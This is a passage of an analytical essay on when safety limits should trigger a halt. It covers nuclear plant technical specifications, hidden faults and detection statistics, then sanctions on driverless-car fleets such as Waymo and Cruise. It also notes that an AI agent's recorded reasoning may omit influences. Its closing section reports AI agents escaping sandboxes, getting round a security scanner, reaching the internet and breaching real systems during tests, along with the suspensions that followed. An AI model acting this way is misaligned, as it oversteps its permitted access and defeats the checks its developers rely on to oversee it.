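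A limit can also require more than one instrument to show a violation. The axial flux difference counts as outside its band only when at least two detectors show it there. If a plant had four detectors, each with an independent 5% chance of a false reading, at least one would be wrong 18.5% of the time, but two or more would be wrong only 1.4% of the time. These percentages don't apply if the errors share a cause, such as a mistake in calibrating all four.

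## Violations that are hard to observe

Limits on temperature or power distribution work because instruments measure those quantities continuously. But a standby generator with a seized fuel pump shows no sign of trouble until someone tries to start it. Nobody then knows when the fault began, and the plant may already have gone without a working generator for longer than the rules allow for the repair.

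### The days before the clock starts

Under the NRC's standard text, operators start each diesel generator every 31 days and have 72 hours to repair one that fails, counted from when the test reveals the fault. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, it will have existed for 15.5 days, on average, before the second test reveals it. That is about five times as long as the time allowed for repair.

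The table applies this to the invented plant, where losing a generator raises the core damage frequency by 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

| Period without the generator | Length | Added core damage probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before discovery, on average | 15.5 days | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Before discovery, at worst | 31 days | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Permitted repair | 3 days | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The worst case alone exceeds the 1 × 10⁻⁵ limit for a calculated completion time, but owners start that calculation when they discover the fault. Their risk models cover the hidden days indirectly, through a generator's average chance of failing when the plant needs it, which includes faults that no test has yet revealed. The models spread this risk over the whole year instead of adding it to a particular outage.

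Testing more often shortens the hidden period, but the generator may be unavailable during each test. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per day, tests take place every T days, and each test takes the generator out of service for τ days, then:

fraction of time unavailable, apart from repairs ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

The total is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For a generator that develops a hidden fault once every eight years and loses four hours to each test, the best interval is about 31 days. A generator that failed four times as often would need a test about every 16 days. Tests also cause wear, and some faults begin under the strain of a test, so they have no hidden period. The engine failure at Palo Verde may have been one of these.

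### Late, missed and faulty tests

In the NRC's standard text, a failed test means the plant does not meet its limiting condition, and the completion time begins. Operators who notice a fault between tests must also act at once, without waiting for the next test.

Operators can normally extend a test interval by 25%, so a 31-day interval can become almost 39 days. The NRC intends this as scheduling flexibility. An operator who used the full extension every time would raise the average hidden period from 15.5 days to 19.4.

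Operators who discover a missed test do not have to assume that the equipment is broken. They have 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to carry out the test, and they must assess the risk if they take more than 24 hours. A monthly test could therefore take place almost 70 days after the previous one. Most tests find the equipment working, so an immediate shutdown would usually be a false halt. The Department of Energy (DOE) guide for its own sites allows only 24 hours or one interval, whichever is shorter, as Heffner and colleagues noted in their study of those sites.

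Passing a late test does not always prove that the equipment worked in the meantime. A pipe that is dry in June was probably dry in March, because leaks do not repair themselves. But a room that is above freezing today may have been below freezing last week.

Staff at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas used an uncalibrated thermometer for many years to check that the pump houses of the fire-fighting system were above freezing. When they discovered the mistake in March 2017, they repeated the measurement, found the temperature acceptable and reported the event at the "informational" level. Heffner and colleagues thought the event belonged in the high category, because one good reading could not make up for years of unreliable ones.

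At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, a procedure for checking the space above the waste in storage tanks listed unsuitable instruments and the wrong measurement uncertainty. Staff were supposed to make the check every 36 hours, or about 730 times in the three years before anyone found the errors, and a count of completed checks would have shown full compliance throughout. The contractor conceded that staff had probably relied on an unsuitable instrument at some point, but argued that there was no violation because they had followed an approved procedure. The investigators disagreed because the check was meant to show that the tanks met their limit.

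### Deciding when a violation began

The completion time for a hidden fault could start when the fault occurs, when anyone at the plant first notices it, or when the responsible manager declares that the limit is unmet. Under DOE's guide, it starts at the declaration.

The NRC also gives operators the full completion time once they know about a fault. However, its inspectors can then ask when the fault began and whether operators should have found it sooner. If it went undiscovered for longer than the completion time, the NRC can cite the owner for failing to meet the limiting condition, even if the crew made the repair on time. Suppose the limit is 72 hours, operators should have noticed the fault immediately, and the reactor stays at full power:

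| Time before discovery | Time from discovery to repair | Total | Result under the NRC's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 70 hours | 130 hours | No violation of the limit |
| 80 hours | 1 hour | 81 hours | Violation, because the fault went unnoticed too long |
| 10 hours | 80 hours | 90 hours | Violation, because the repair was late |

The plant with the longest total outage is the only one that complies. A limit on total outage time would be more consistent, but a crew that discovered an old fault could have no time left to repair it.

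The NRC applied its approach at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A faulty valve left part of the emergency cooling equipment inoperable from 13 March 2009 until maintenance workers discovered it on 23 October 2010. The fault had lasted 589 days, far longer than the seven days the plant's specifications allowed. The NRC decided that the owner should have known earlier and issued a Red finding, the most serious kind. Under DOE's guide, an owner who finished the repair within a week of declaring the fault would have committed no violation. One DOE manager told the investigators this would be true even if a safety control had been out of service for years.

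### Cases from the weapons sites

Heffner and colleagues interviewed federal and contractor staff at five sites between August and October 2019. They also read the sites' procedures and searched two to three years of event reports for faults that had outlasted their completion times. None of the cases they describe was a violation under DOE's guide, and the researchers could find these cases only because managers had chosen to report them anyway. The study therefore shows that such cases happen, but not how often.

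At Hanford, an operator recorded an unsatisfactory waste container on 29 January 2018. The next day a colleague marked the checklist with a red sticky note for the operations manager, but an emergency drill took up the day and they did not discuss it until 1 February. Managers stopped work in the area immediately, as required, once they declared the limit unmet, three days after the inspection. They reported a violation because staff should have known on 29 January that the limit was unmet. A review then found two earlier cases of the same kind, which the site did not report separately.

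For just over a day in June 2017, a building at Los Alamos in New Mexico held more radioactive waste than its limit allowed. Staff had not yet entered the data for one container, and by the time they did, the building was back within its limit. The site reported a violation, but DOE staff told the investigators that they had been too cautious and would not report the same event today.

Evaluating a suspected fault can also delay the start of the time limit for responding to it. Most sites did not declare a limit unmet until they had decided whether a leak or vibration made the equipment inoperable. Their procedures typically suggested finishing this evaluation within 72 hours but did not require it. A fault that operators had to repair within 24 hours could therefore be under evaluation for three days before the 24 hours began. Only the Y-12 plant in Tennessee based the time for evaluation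 on the completion time, normally allowing half of it, up to 48 hours. Heffner and colleagues recommended declaring the limit unmet at the start and withdrawing the declaration if the equipment proved to be sound. This would cause some unnecessary responses, but operators could usually reverse them.

At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, some rules banned flammable items from an area and required staff to remove any they found. Because removal was part of the rule, finding a banned item was not a violation, even if the item had been there for a year. The safety analysis, however, might have assumed that no such item was ever present.

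Because of practices like these, the investigators found that facilities could run outside their approved limits for "potentially unlimited periods". DOE's approach also gave staff little incentive to look for faults, since an undiscovered fault required no action and could not become a violation.

### The Department of Energy's response

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can recommend changes but not order them. In February 2020 it recommended that DOE turn its guidance on technical safety requirements into binding rules. DOE rejected eight of the 11 elements that June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg in 'Draft Final'* (2020). The board sent DOE the study by Heffner and colleagues that August. When DNFSB (2021) revised the recommendation, it asked DOE to address the study's findings, and DOE accepted in September 2021.

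In its *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2022), DOE promised a new nuclear safety order with requirements on this subject. DOE maintained that its existing rules were "fully adequate" but said they could be improved. The DNFSB replied that parts of the plan did not fully adopt its recommendation, though it thought the plan could bring improvements.

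DOE planned to issue the order within two years of authorising the project. DOE's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements*, a list of the correspondence, shows that DOE submitted this milestone in December 2022 and revised it the following July. But in a February 2026 update to a list of DOE's standards, DNFSB (2026) still marked the order as not issued and included the 2015 guide. In August 2026 DOE approved a revision of a related order, *Facility Safety* (2026), whose stated purposes cover requirements for design, fire protection, preventing accidental chain reactions, natural hazards and configuration management, but not technical safety requirements. Unless the separate order has appeared since February, the main definition of a violation is still in a guide that sites do not have to follow.

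### Losing the monitors

Some rules treat the loss of an instrument as a deviation in its own right. Reactors have monitors that detect coolant leaks, for example by measuring the water that collects in a sump or the radioactivity of the containment air. If all the required monitors fail, the NRC's standard text requires the plant to go directly to LCO 3.0.3, the default shutdown rule, even if there is no leak.

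The industry considers this too strict. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Revise LCO 3.0.3* (2021), the draft discussed earlier, argues that its 24-hour option is reasonable here. In the meantime, operators can compare the water entering and leaving the cooling system, take air samples, and watch the containment temperature and the level in the tank that replaces lost coolant.

Participants in the 2024 meeting that Honcharik summarised were right to call the loss of monitoring a low-risk condition, at least for a single day. If a dangerous leak begins once in 100 years, the chance of one beginning on a given day is 1 in 36,500. If the other methods would miss half of such leaks, the chance of an unnoticed one is 1 in 73,000. Over a year without monitors it would be 1 in 200, so the condition still needs a time limit. The low risk also depends on operators recognising a leak from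 indirect signs.

### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, operators could not easily tell whether a small leak violated the plant's technical specifications. The specifications banned any leakage through the pressure boundary, the metal walls that hold the coolant in, but allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, since seals and valves often leak a little. Operators could measure total leakage but could not easily trace its source, so in practice a small leak through the boundary had to meet only the looser limit. A leak of a tenth of a gallon a minute would stay well within that limit and still release more than 50,000 gallons in a year.

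Coolant was seeping through cracks in the nozzles, the tubes through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. The coolant contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. Workers found acid deposits on the vessel's lid, or head, during refuelling but did not remove them all. Deposits also collected on the containment's air coolers, and rust and acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which staff had to change unusually often. Leaking joints above the head could explain some of these signs, and staff did not connect the signs with corrosion of the head.

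In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around similar nozzles. A nozzle that broke off would leave a hole in the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order requiring an earlier shutdown, but the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

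The inspection found cracked nozzles. In March, workers repairing one of them discovered a cavity beside it about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back the coolant.

An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the damage had been preventable, and that the agency, the plant and the industry had not followed up properly on earlier leaks. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, criticised the decision to let the plant run until February. It found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted. GAO also found that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given it an inaccurate picture of the plant, which it had considered a good performer.

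The rule allowed no leakage at all, but it took effect only once someone had confirmed a leak. Workers could not inspect the nozzles properly while the reactor was running, so the NRC could not find out whether a halt was justified without halting the plant. In such cases it makes more sense to base the threshold on the probability of a violation than on proof of one. By late 2001 that probability was high, because other reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles.

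The seven-week delay did less harm than the years in which nobody investigated the deposits and clogged filters. A rule requiring an explanation whenever filters needed changing several times as often as usual would have taken little effort to follow, and it might have led someone to inspect the head much sooner.

### How much a clean record proves

When inspectors check only some of a system's actions and miss some of the violations in those, the absence of recorded violations can mean very little. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a violation which occurs is noticed and recorded. If a fraction q of all actions are violations, each check records one with probability pq. The chance of recording none in n independent checks is:

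(1 − pq)ⁿ ≈ e^(−npq)

This falls to 5% when npq is about 3, which gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

q ≤ 3 ÷ (np)

Suppose inspectors notice 60% of violations and find none in 1,000 actions. The upper bound on the true violation rate is then 3 ÷ (1,000 × 0.6) = 0.005, or 500 in every 100,000 actions.

| Detection probability | Upper bound after 1,000 clean checks | Clean checks needed to show a rate below 100 in 100,000 |
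|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 60% | 500 in 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 1,000 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 in 100,000 | 30,000 |

Doubling the probability that a check detects a violation helps as much as doubling the number of checks, and may cost less. The checks must also be a random sample. If a crew knows that inspectors come on weekday mornings, 1,000 clean checks at those times are little evidence of what happens on Saturday night.

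Inspectors can estimate p by planting violations. If they plant 50 and reviewers find 30, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. At 46%, the bound rises from 500 to about 650 in 100,000. The estimate is too high if planted violations are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely when someone is hiding the real ones. The same problem affects reviews of an AI agent's actions, especially if its recorded reasoning omits some of what influenced them.

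Another method compares the findings of two inspectors who examine the same actions independently. Suppose the first finds 12 violations, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first inspector found six of the second's ten, which suggests that the first detects 60% of violations and that the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because both inspectors tend to notice obvious violations and miss obscure ones.

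### Adjusting a threshold for missed violations

The earlier rule of halting at three violations in 1,000 hours, with a tolerable rate of one and an intolerable rate of three, assumed that operators recorded every violation. If operators notice only 60% of violations, the average numbers recorded fall to 0.6 and 1.8, and the error rates change:

| Rule | Detection probability | False halts | Missed halts |
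|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at three recorded | 100% | 8% | 42% |
| Halt at three recorded | 60% | 2% | 73% |
| Halt at two recorded | 60% | 12% | 46% |

Lowering the threshold to two brings missed halts back to about their original level, at the cost of more false halts.

This adjustment works only if the detection probability is known fairly well. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, a tolerable system with 1 violation per 1,000 hours and an intolerable system with 3 could both record 0.9 on average, because operators might notice 90% of violations in the first and only 30% in the second. No threshold on the recorded count can distinguish these two systems, however long the record.

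Better data about detection would help in a way that more data about violations would not. If tests with planted violations showed that operators noticed at least 60% of them, an intolerable system would record at least 1.8 violations per 1,000 hours on average and a tolerable one no more than 1. A regulator could set a minimum detection probability alongside the limit on violations and treat failure to demonstrate that minimum as a deviation, much as the NRC treats the loss of leak monitors. Operators would have to halt the system if they could not restore monitoring within a limited time.

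### When penalties reduce reporting

Many violations are recorded only because the people responsible report them. If a certain number of reports triggers a penalty, the threshold can discourage reporting and make violations less likely to be detected.

Suppose a plant has ten violations a year and its staff report eight. A new penalty makes staff more careful, and violations fall to eight. But the penalty also makes staff less willing to report, and they report only three. The recorded number has fallen by more than 60%, while the true number has fallen by 20%. A regulator that saw only the reports would overestimate the improvement and might relax its inspections.

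The pressure to conceal a violation is greatest just below the threshold. If a third report would force a shutdown costing $2 million, and inspectors would discover a concealed violation 10% of the time, reporting it is cheaper only if the penalty for concealment exceeds $20 million. Most people do not decide this purely on cost, but a modest fine for false records may not deter concealment when a halt is expensive. FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million after admitting that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of Davis-Besse's reactor head and earlier inspections of it.

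Violation counts can also fall without dishonesty. Savannah River changed its guidance so that failing to notice an unmet limit counted as a violation only if operators then took a required action late. The site gave Heffner and colleagues a list of past events that it had reported as violations but would no longer count. In one, operators recorded a generator as back in service while a substitute was still connected. Emergency power was available throughout, so the change is defensible, and the site said it might still report such an event as a management concern. But its violation count would drop even if operators lost track of equipment as often as before.

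Regulators can reduce the motive for concealment by penalising a violation less when the operator reports it, as the NRC does with some problems that owners find themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration goes further and will generally not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. Such reports help investigators learn what goes wrong, but they are a poor basis for a halt threshold because the number received depends on how willing people are to report. A threshold needs a count that the operator cannot easily influence, such as violations found through random inspections or automatic recordings.

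## How regulators apply graded sanctions to driverless cars

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film any vehicle passing while children are getting on or off. During the 2025–26 school year, the cameras repeatedly caught Waymo's driverless taxis doing this. The recordings provide a count of violations, and Waymo cannot easily influence that count. But regulators had no rule for how many violations would justify taking the cars off the road.

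### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces violations by the company's cars to software released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

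| Date | Event | Austin's count for the school year |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case | – |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opens an investigation | – |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars | – |
| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop driving at bus times | 19 |
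| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation | 23 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked | No public total |

The counts come from the school district. *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (Community Impact, 2025) reported 20 violations, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23, along with nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

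The recall did not take any cars out of service. Waymo owned all of them and had finished installing the fix three weeks before it filed the paperwork.

In its November letter, the district said five more violations had occurred that month after Waymo updated its software, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may not yet have had the full fix, but that cannot explain a violation on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. A school transport official lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, he told School Transportation News (*NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*).

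A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

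The district counted every time a Waymo illegally passed a bus. This is the better measure for deciding whether to halt, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the software or the remote assistant made the mistake. An engineer counting only violations caused by the August software could have restarted the count on 17 November.

NHTSA's latest query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

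Without the total and the dates, readers can't tell much from "most" about whether the fix helped, because the period after it was much longer. If there were 20 violations in the eight school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That would be a real improvement, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

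### The request to stop at bus times

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off Austin's roads only from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a little over eight hours each school day. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request.

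When the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, Waymo's safety chief said that the company's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States, that none of the violations had led to a collision, and that Waymo was confident its cars did better than human drivers. He also cited the district's success in reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

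The comparison with human drivers depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus. Waymo's 23 violations in about half a school year would be 46 in a full year, or one for every 220 violations by human drivers. Waymo's violation rate was therefore lower than the human rate only if its cars made up more than one in 220 of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin. That share would have to be larger now, because human violations have fallen.

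The missing denominator is therefore the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in Austin. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for this figure for every car. Waymo's public figure of thousands of encounters a week covers the whole country, so dividing Austin's violations by it would make the cars look much safer than they are.

A rate below the human average would not be enough to decide whether to suspend service. A regulator cannot correct thousands of careless drivers at once, but Waymo can correct or restrict its whole fleet, so it is reasonable to expect more of the company. But during a suspension, some passengers would have switched to human-driven cars. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. If that is right, suspending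 Waymo for eight hours a day could have caused some injuries while preventing others.

Waymo has suspended service for other faults. In May 2026 it paused operations in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, and it stopped using freeways because the cars were driving into construction zones.

### How one crash halted Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost its right to carry passengers in California after a single crash, but it already had a poor record. In August 2023, days after the state let it run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews and got stuck at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, could formally only suspend or revoke them, but it instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the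 California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Later that month, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits (the Assembly's paper uses both "suspended" and "revoked"). The DMV said the company had misrepresented the crash, allegedly by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained the permits, and General Motors later closed the service.

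The table compares this with other American cases.

| Case | What happened | Company's account | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2021 | One test car hit a road divider and a sign | Not in dispute | DMV withdrew its permit |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Repeated blockages and a collision with a fire engine | Not in dispute | Fleet halved by agreement |
| Cruise, October 2023 | One car dragged a pedestrian | DMV said it was misleading | Driverless service halted |
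| Waymo, Austin, 2025–26 | At least 23 illegal passes, no collisions | Waymo reported the fault but refused to stop | Recall, with service continuing |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | One car hit a child, who had minor injuries | Reported the same day | Federal investigation |
| Waymo, California freeways, 2026 | Repeated entry into construction zones, no injuries | Waymo stressed the lack of injuries | Freeway ban |

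In these cases, a single crash led to the complete halts, while repeated violations without serious harm led to partial restrictions or none. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially because different authorities handled them. The DMV can withdraw a company's permit to operate in California. The Austin school district could only make requests, and the NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, as Lung and Carlson noted in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). Waymo might have faced a restriction if its cars had been passing school buses in Los Angeles.

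It is harder to tell how much a company's honesty affects the sanction. Cruise's crash was more serious than Waymo's collision in Santa Monica, which Waymo reported to the federal regulator within hours, according to NHTSA (2026). The DMV might have halted Cruise even if the company had shown the whole video. It also withdrew Pony.ai's permit, although that company's honesty was not in dispute.

There is still good reason to halt a company's cars for a misleading account alone, because regulators rely on the company's video and data to work out what its cars did. If they cannot trust that evidence, a low violation count no longer supports letting the cars run, just as a reactor's clean leak record means little when its leak monitors are broken. A company that has hidden one dangerous event may have hidden others.

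### California's new steps

The Cruise case showed that the DMV needed measures between an informal agreement and a full halt. The department adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Step | What happens | Number set in the rules |
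|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer records an alleged traffic violation | The company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury |
| Investigation | The DMV can request video and driving data | No number of notices that requires it |
| Operating restriction | The DMV limits the fleet's size, area, type of road, speed, hours or weather, or requires a person in the car | No number of violations |
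| Suspension or revocation | The company loses its permit for a time or permanently | No number of violations |

Police could issue notices from 1 July 2026, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and other legal and news reports. (The Assembly's paper gives 1 January, almost four months before the DMV adopted the rules.)

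A notice carries no set penalty. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the DMV says "repeated or severe" noncompliance may lead to the later steps. The DMV has not defined either word. Human drivers pay fines for tickets and lose their licences after a certain number of violations.

The limit for human drivers would not work for a fleet. Waymo has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, and together they drive more in a day than most people do in years. A limit of a few violations a year would halt almost any fleet of that size, even one that drove much better than people. The limit would have to be a rate, such as violations per million miles or per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses.

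The DMV's count of notices may also be incomplete. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly's staff could not tell how an officer would check that the notice had arrived. The DMV therefore depends on the company for a count that could lead to sanctions against that company. The police could fix this at little cost by sending a copy directly to the DMV.

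California does set mileage requirements for earning a permit. Makers of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before offering a commercial service. The requirement is lower for slow vehicles and higher for heavy lorries. Even 50,000 miles without a recorded violation would show only that the rate was probably below one in 17,000 miles. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. At one violation per 17,000 miles, a fleet driving that far would commit about 3,600 violations.

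### The freeway ban of November 2026

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times in Arizona and California. The company stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Unlike the school-bus recall, this one included an operating restriction, which kept the cars away from the hazard while engineers worked on the software.

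Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and said they had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other American markets. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

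The freeway ban resembles moving a reactor to a mode that does not need the broken equipment. Cars that stay off freeways cannot drive into a freeway construction zone, and the rest of the service continues. The Austin district's request would have worked the same way, by keeping the cars off the road during the hours when children use the buses. California's new rules would let the DMV impose a similar limit on operating hours.

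The weak point is the return to service. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the department has not announced how many successful tests it requires. This matters because, as the July return showed, the failure of the earlier correction took about four months to lead to a ban. A better condition would require a set number of trips through realistic closures, with safety drivers on board, and limit how many the cars could get wrong.

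On 20 November Waymo said it had filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy. The freeway suspension was still in place and NHTSA's school-bus query was still open, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Sanctions under the British Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains a similar range of sanctions. The government can issue a compliance notice requiring a company to correct a problem, a redress notice requiring it to make up for harm, or a fine. It can also change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation to drive itself. The Act uses "careful and competent human drivers" as its safety standard but does not specify how many traffic offences would trigger a sanction.

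The Act covers candour more explicitly than California's rules for notices. A company can commit a criminal offence by giving false safety information or withholding information it must provide. Under such a law, a company that showed a regulator only part of a crash video could face prosecution as well as a halt.

Much of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and implement the full Act from the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full set of sanctions is not yet in force, so there is no enforcement record to compare with California's.

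### Stopping one car and halting a fleet

A worn brake may justify stopping only one car, but a software fault usually affects every car running the same version. Pony.ai's test car crashed in 2021 because of a rounding error that could make the driving software shut down. The later recall covered three cars, all of which needed the correction. Waymo's school-bus recall covered more than 3,000 cars.

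Halting a fleet is also more disruptive, because a city loses thousands of rides at once and all the cars need somewhere to go. A company can usually halt its cars gradually by refusing new bookings, letting current passengers finish their journeys and sending the cars back to the depot. That makes sense if the fault is rare, but if the cars may no longer detect pedestrians, even a short trip to the depot could be more dangerous than stopping where they are.

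A failing car should reach a state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Unlike a reactor in cold shutdown, a stationary car may still be unsafe, depending on where it stops. A car parked at the kerb is usually safe, but one in a traffic lane can cause a collision or block an ambulance, and one on a railway crossing is in immediate danger. Moving to a better place has its own risks. In the Cruise crash, the car had already stopped, then dragged a pedestrian as it tried to get out of the traffic lane.

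A regulator who ordered every driverless car to stop immediately could block roads, because many cars stopping together can cause an obstruction that one car would not. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. A Waymo that waits at a dark junction may be behaving cautiously, but the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

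Under California's new rules, from July 2026, company staff who can see what a car is doing must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an area closed to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. A company that breaks this rule can face restrictions or suspension.

Companies must also report *immobilisations*, including how long each lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars stopped at once. The DMV previously learned about these only from news reports and social media. The definition covers a car stopped in a traffic lane only if it cannot continue and a person has to retrieve or drive it. During the power cut, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, so many of the 1,593 stops might not count. A limit based on these reports could therefore miss a fleet that blocks city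 streets for an hour and then drives away. Counting every stop in a traffic lane that lasted longer than two minutes, except those caused by ordinary congestion, would include such cases.

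## When AI models and agents are suspended

Copies of an AI model have the same faults, just as cars running the same software do. California can withdraw a car company's permit, but in 2026 the company that built an AI model nearly always decided whether to stop it.

Most of the systems involved were *agents*, AI models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Developers train them partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and scores more for succeeding. They usually run these attempts in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems, and many of the violations below were escapes from one. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, announced these suspensions:

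| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A model got round its sandbox and a security scanner | Staff use of that model | Not reported | New safeguards, tested on past failures |
| OpenAI, July–August | Attack on Hugging Face; possible "critical" hacking ability | Many runs with tools, then two weeks of training on models meant for release | Smaller training and evaluation runs | Stronger isolation and monitoring, more evidence of good behaviour |
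| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet through a network gap | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | By implication, less capable models | Gap closed, further attack tests |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not reported | None reported |
| Anthropic, August | Breaches of real systems during tests | Some hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation |
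| Anthropic, November | None; a precaution | New general releases and the start of the next training run | Models already released | Six weeks of security and staffing changes before training |

### OpenAI's long-running model

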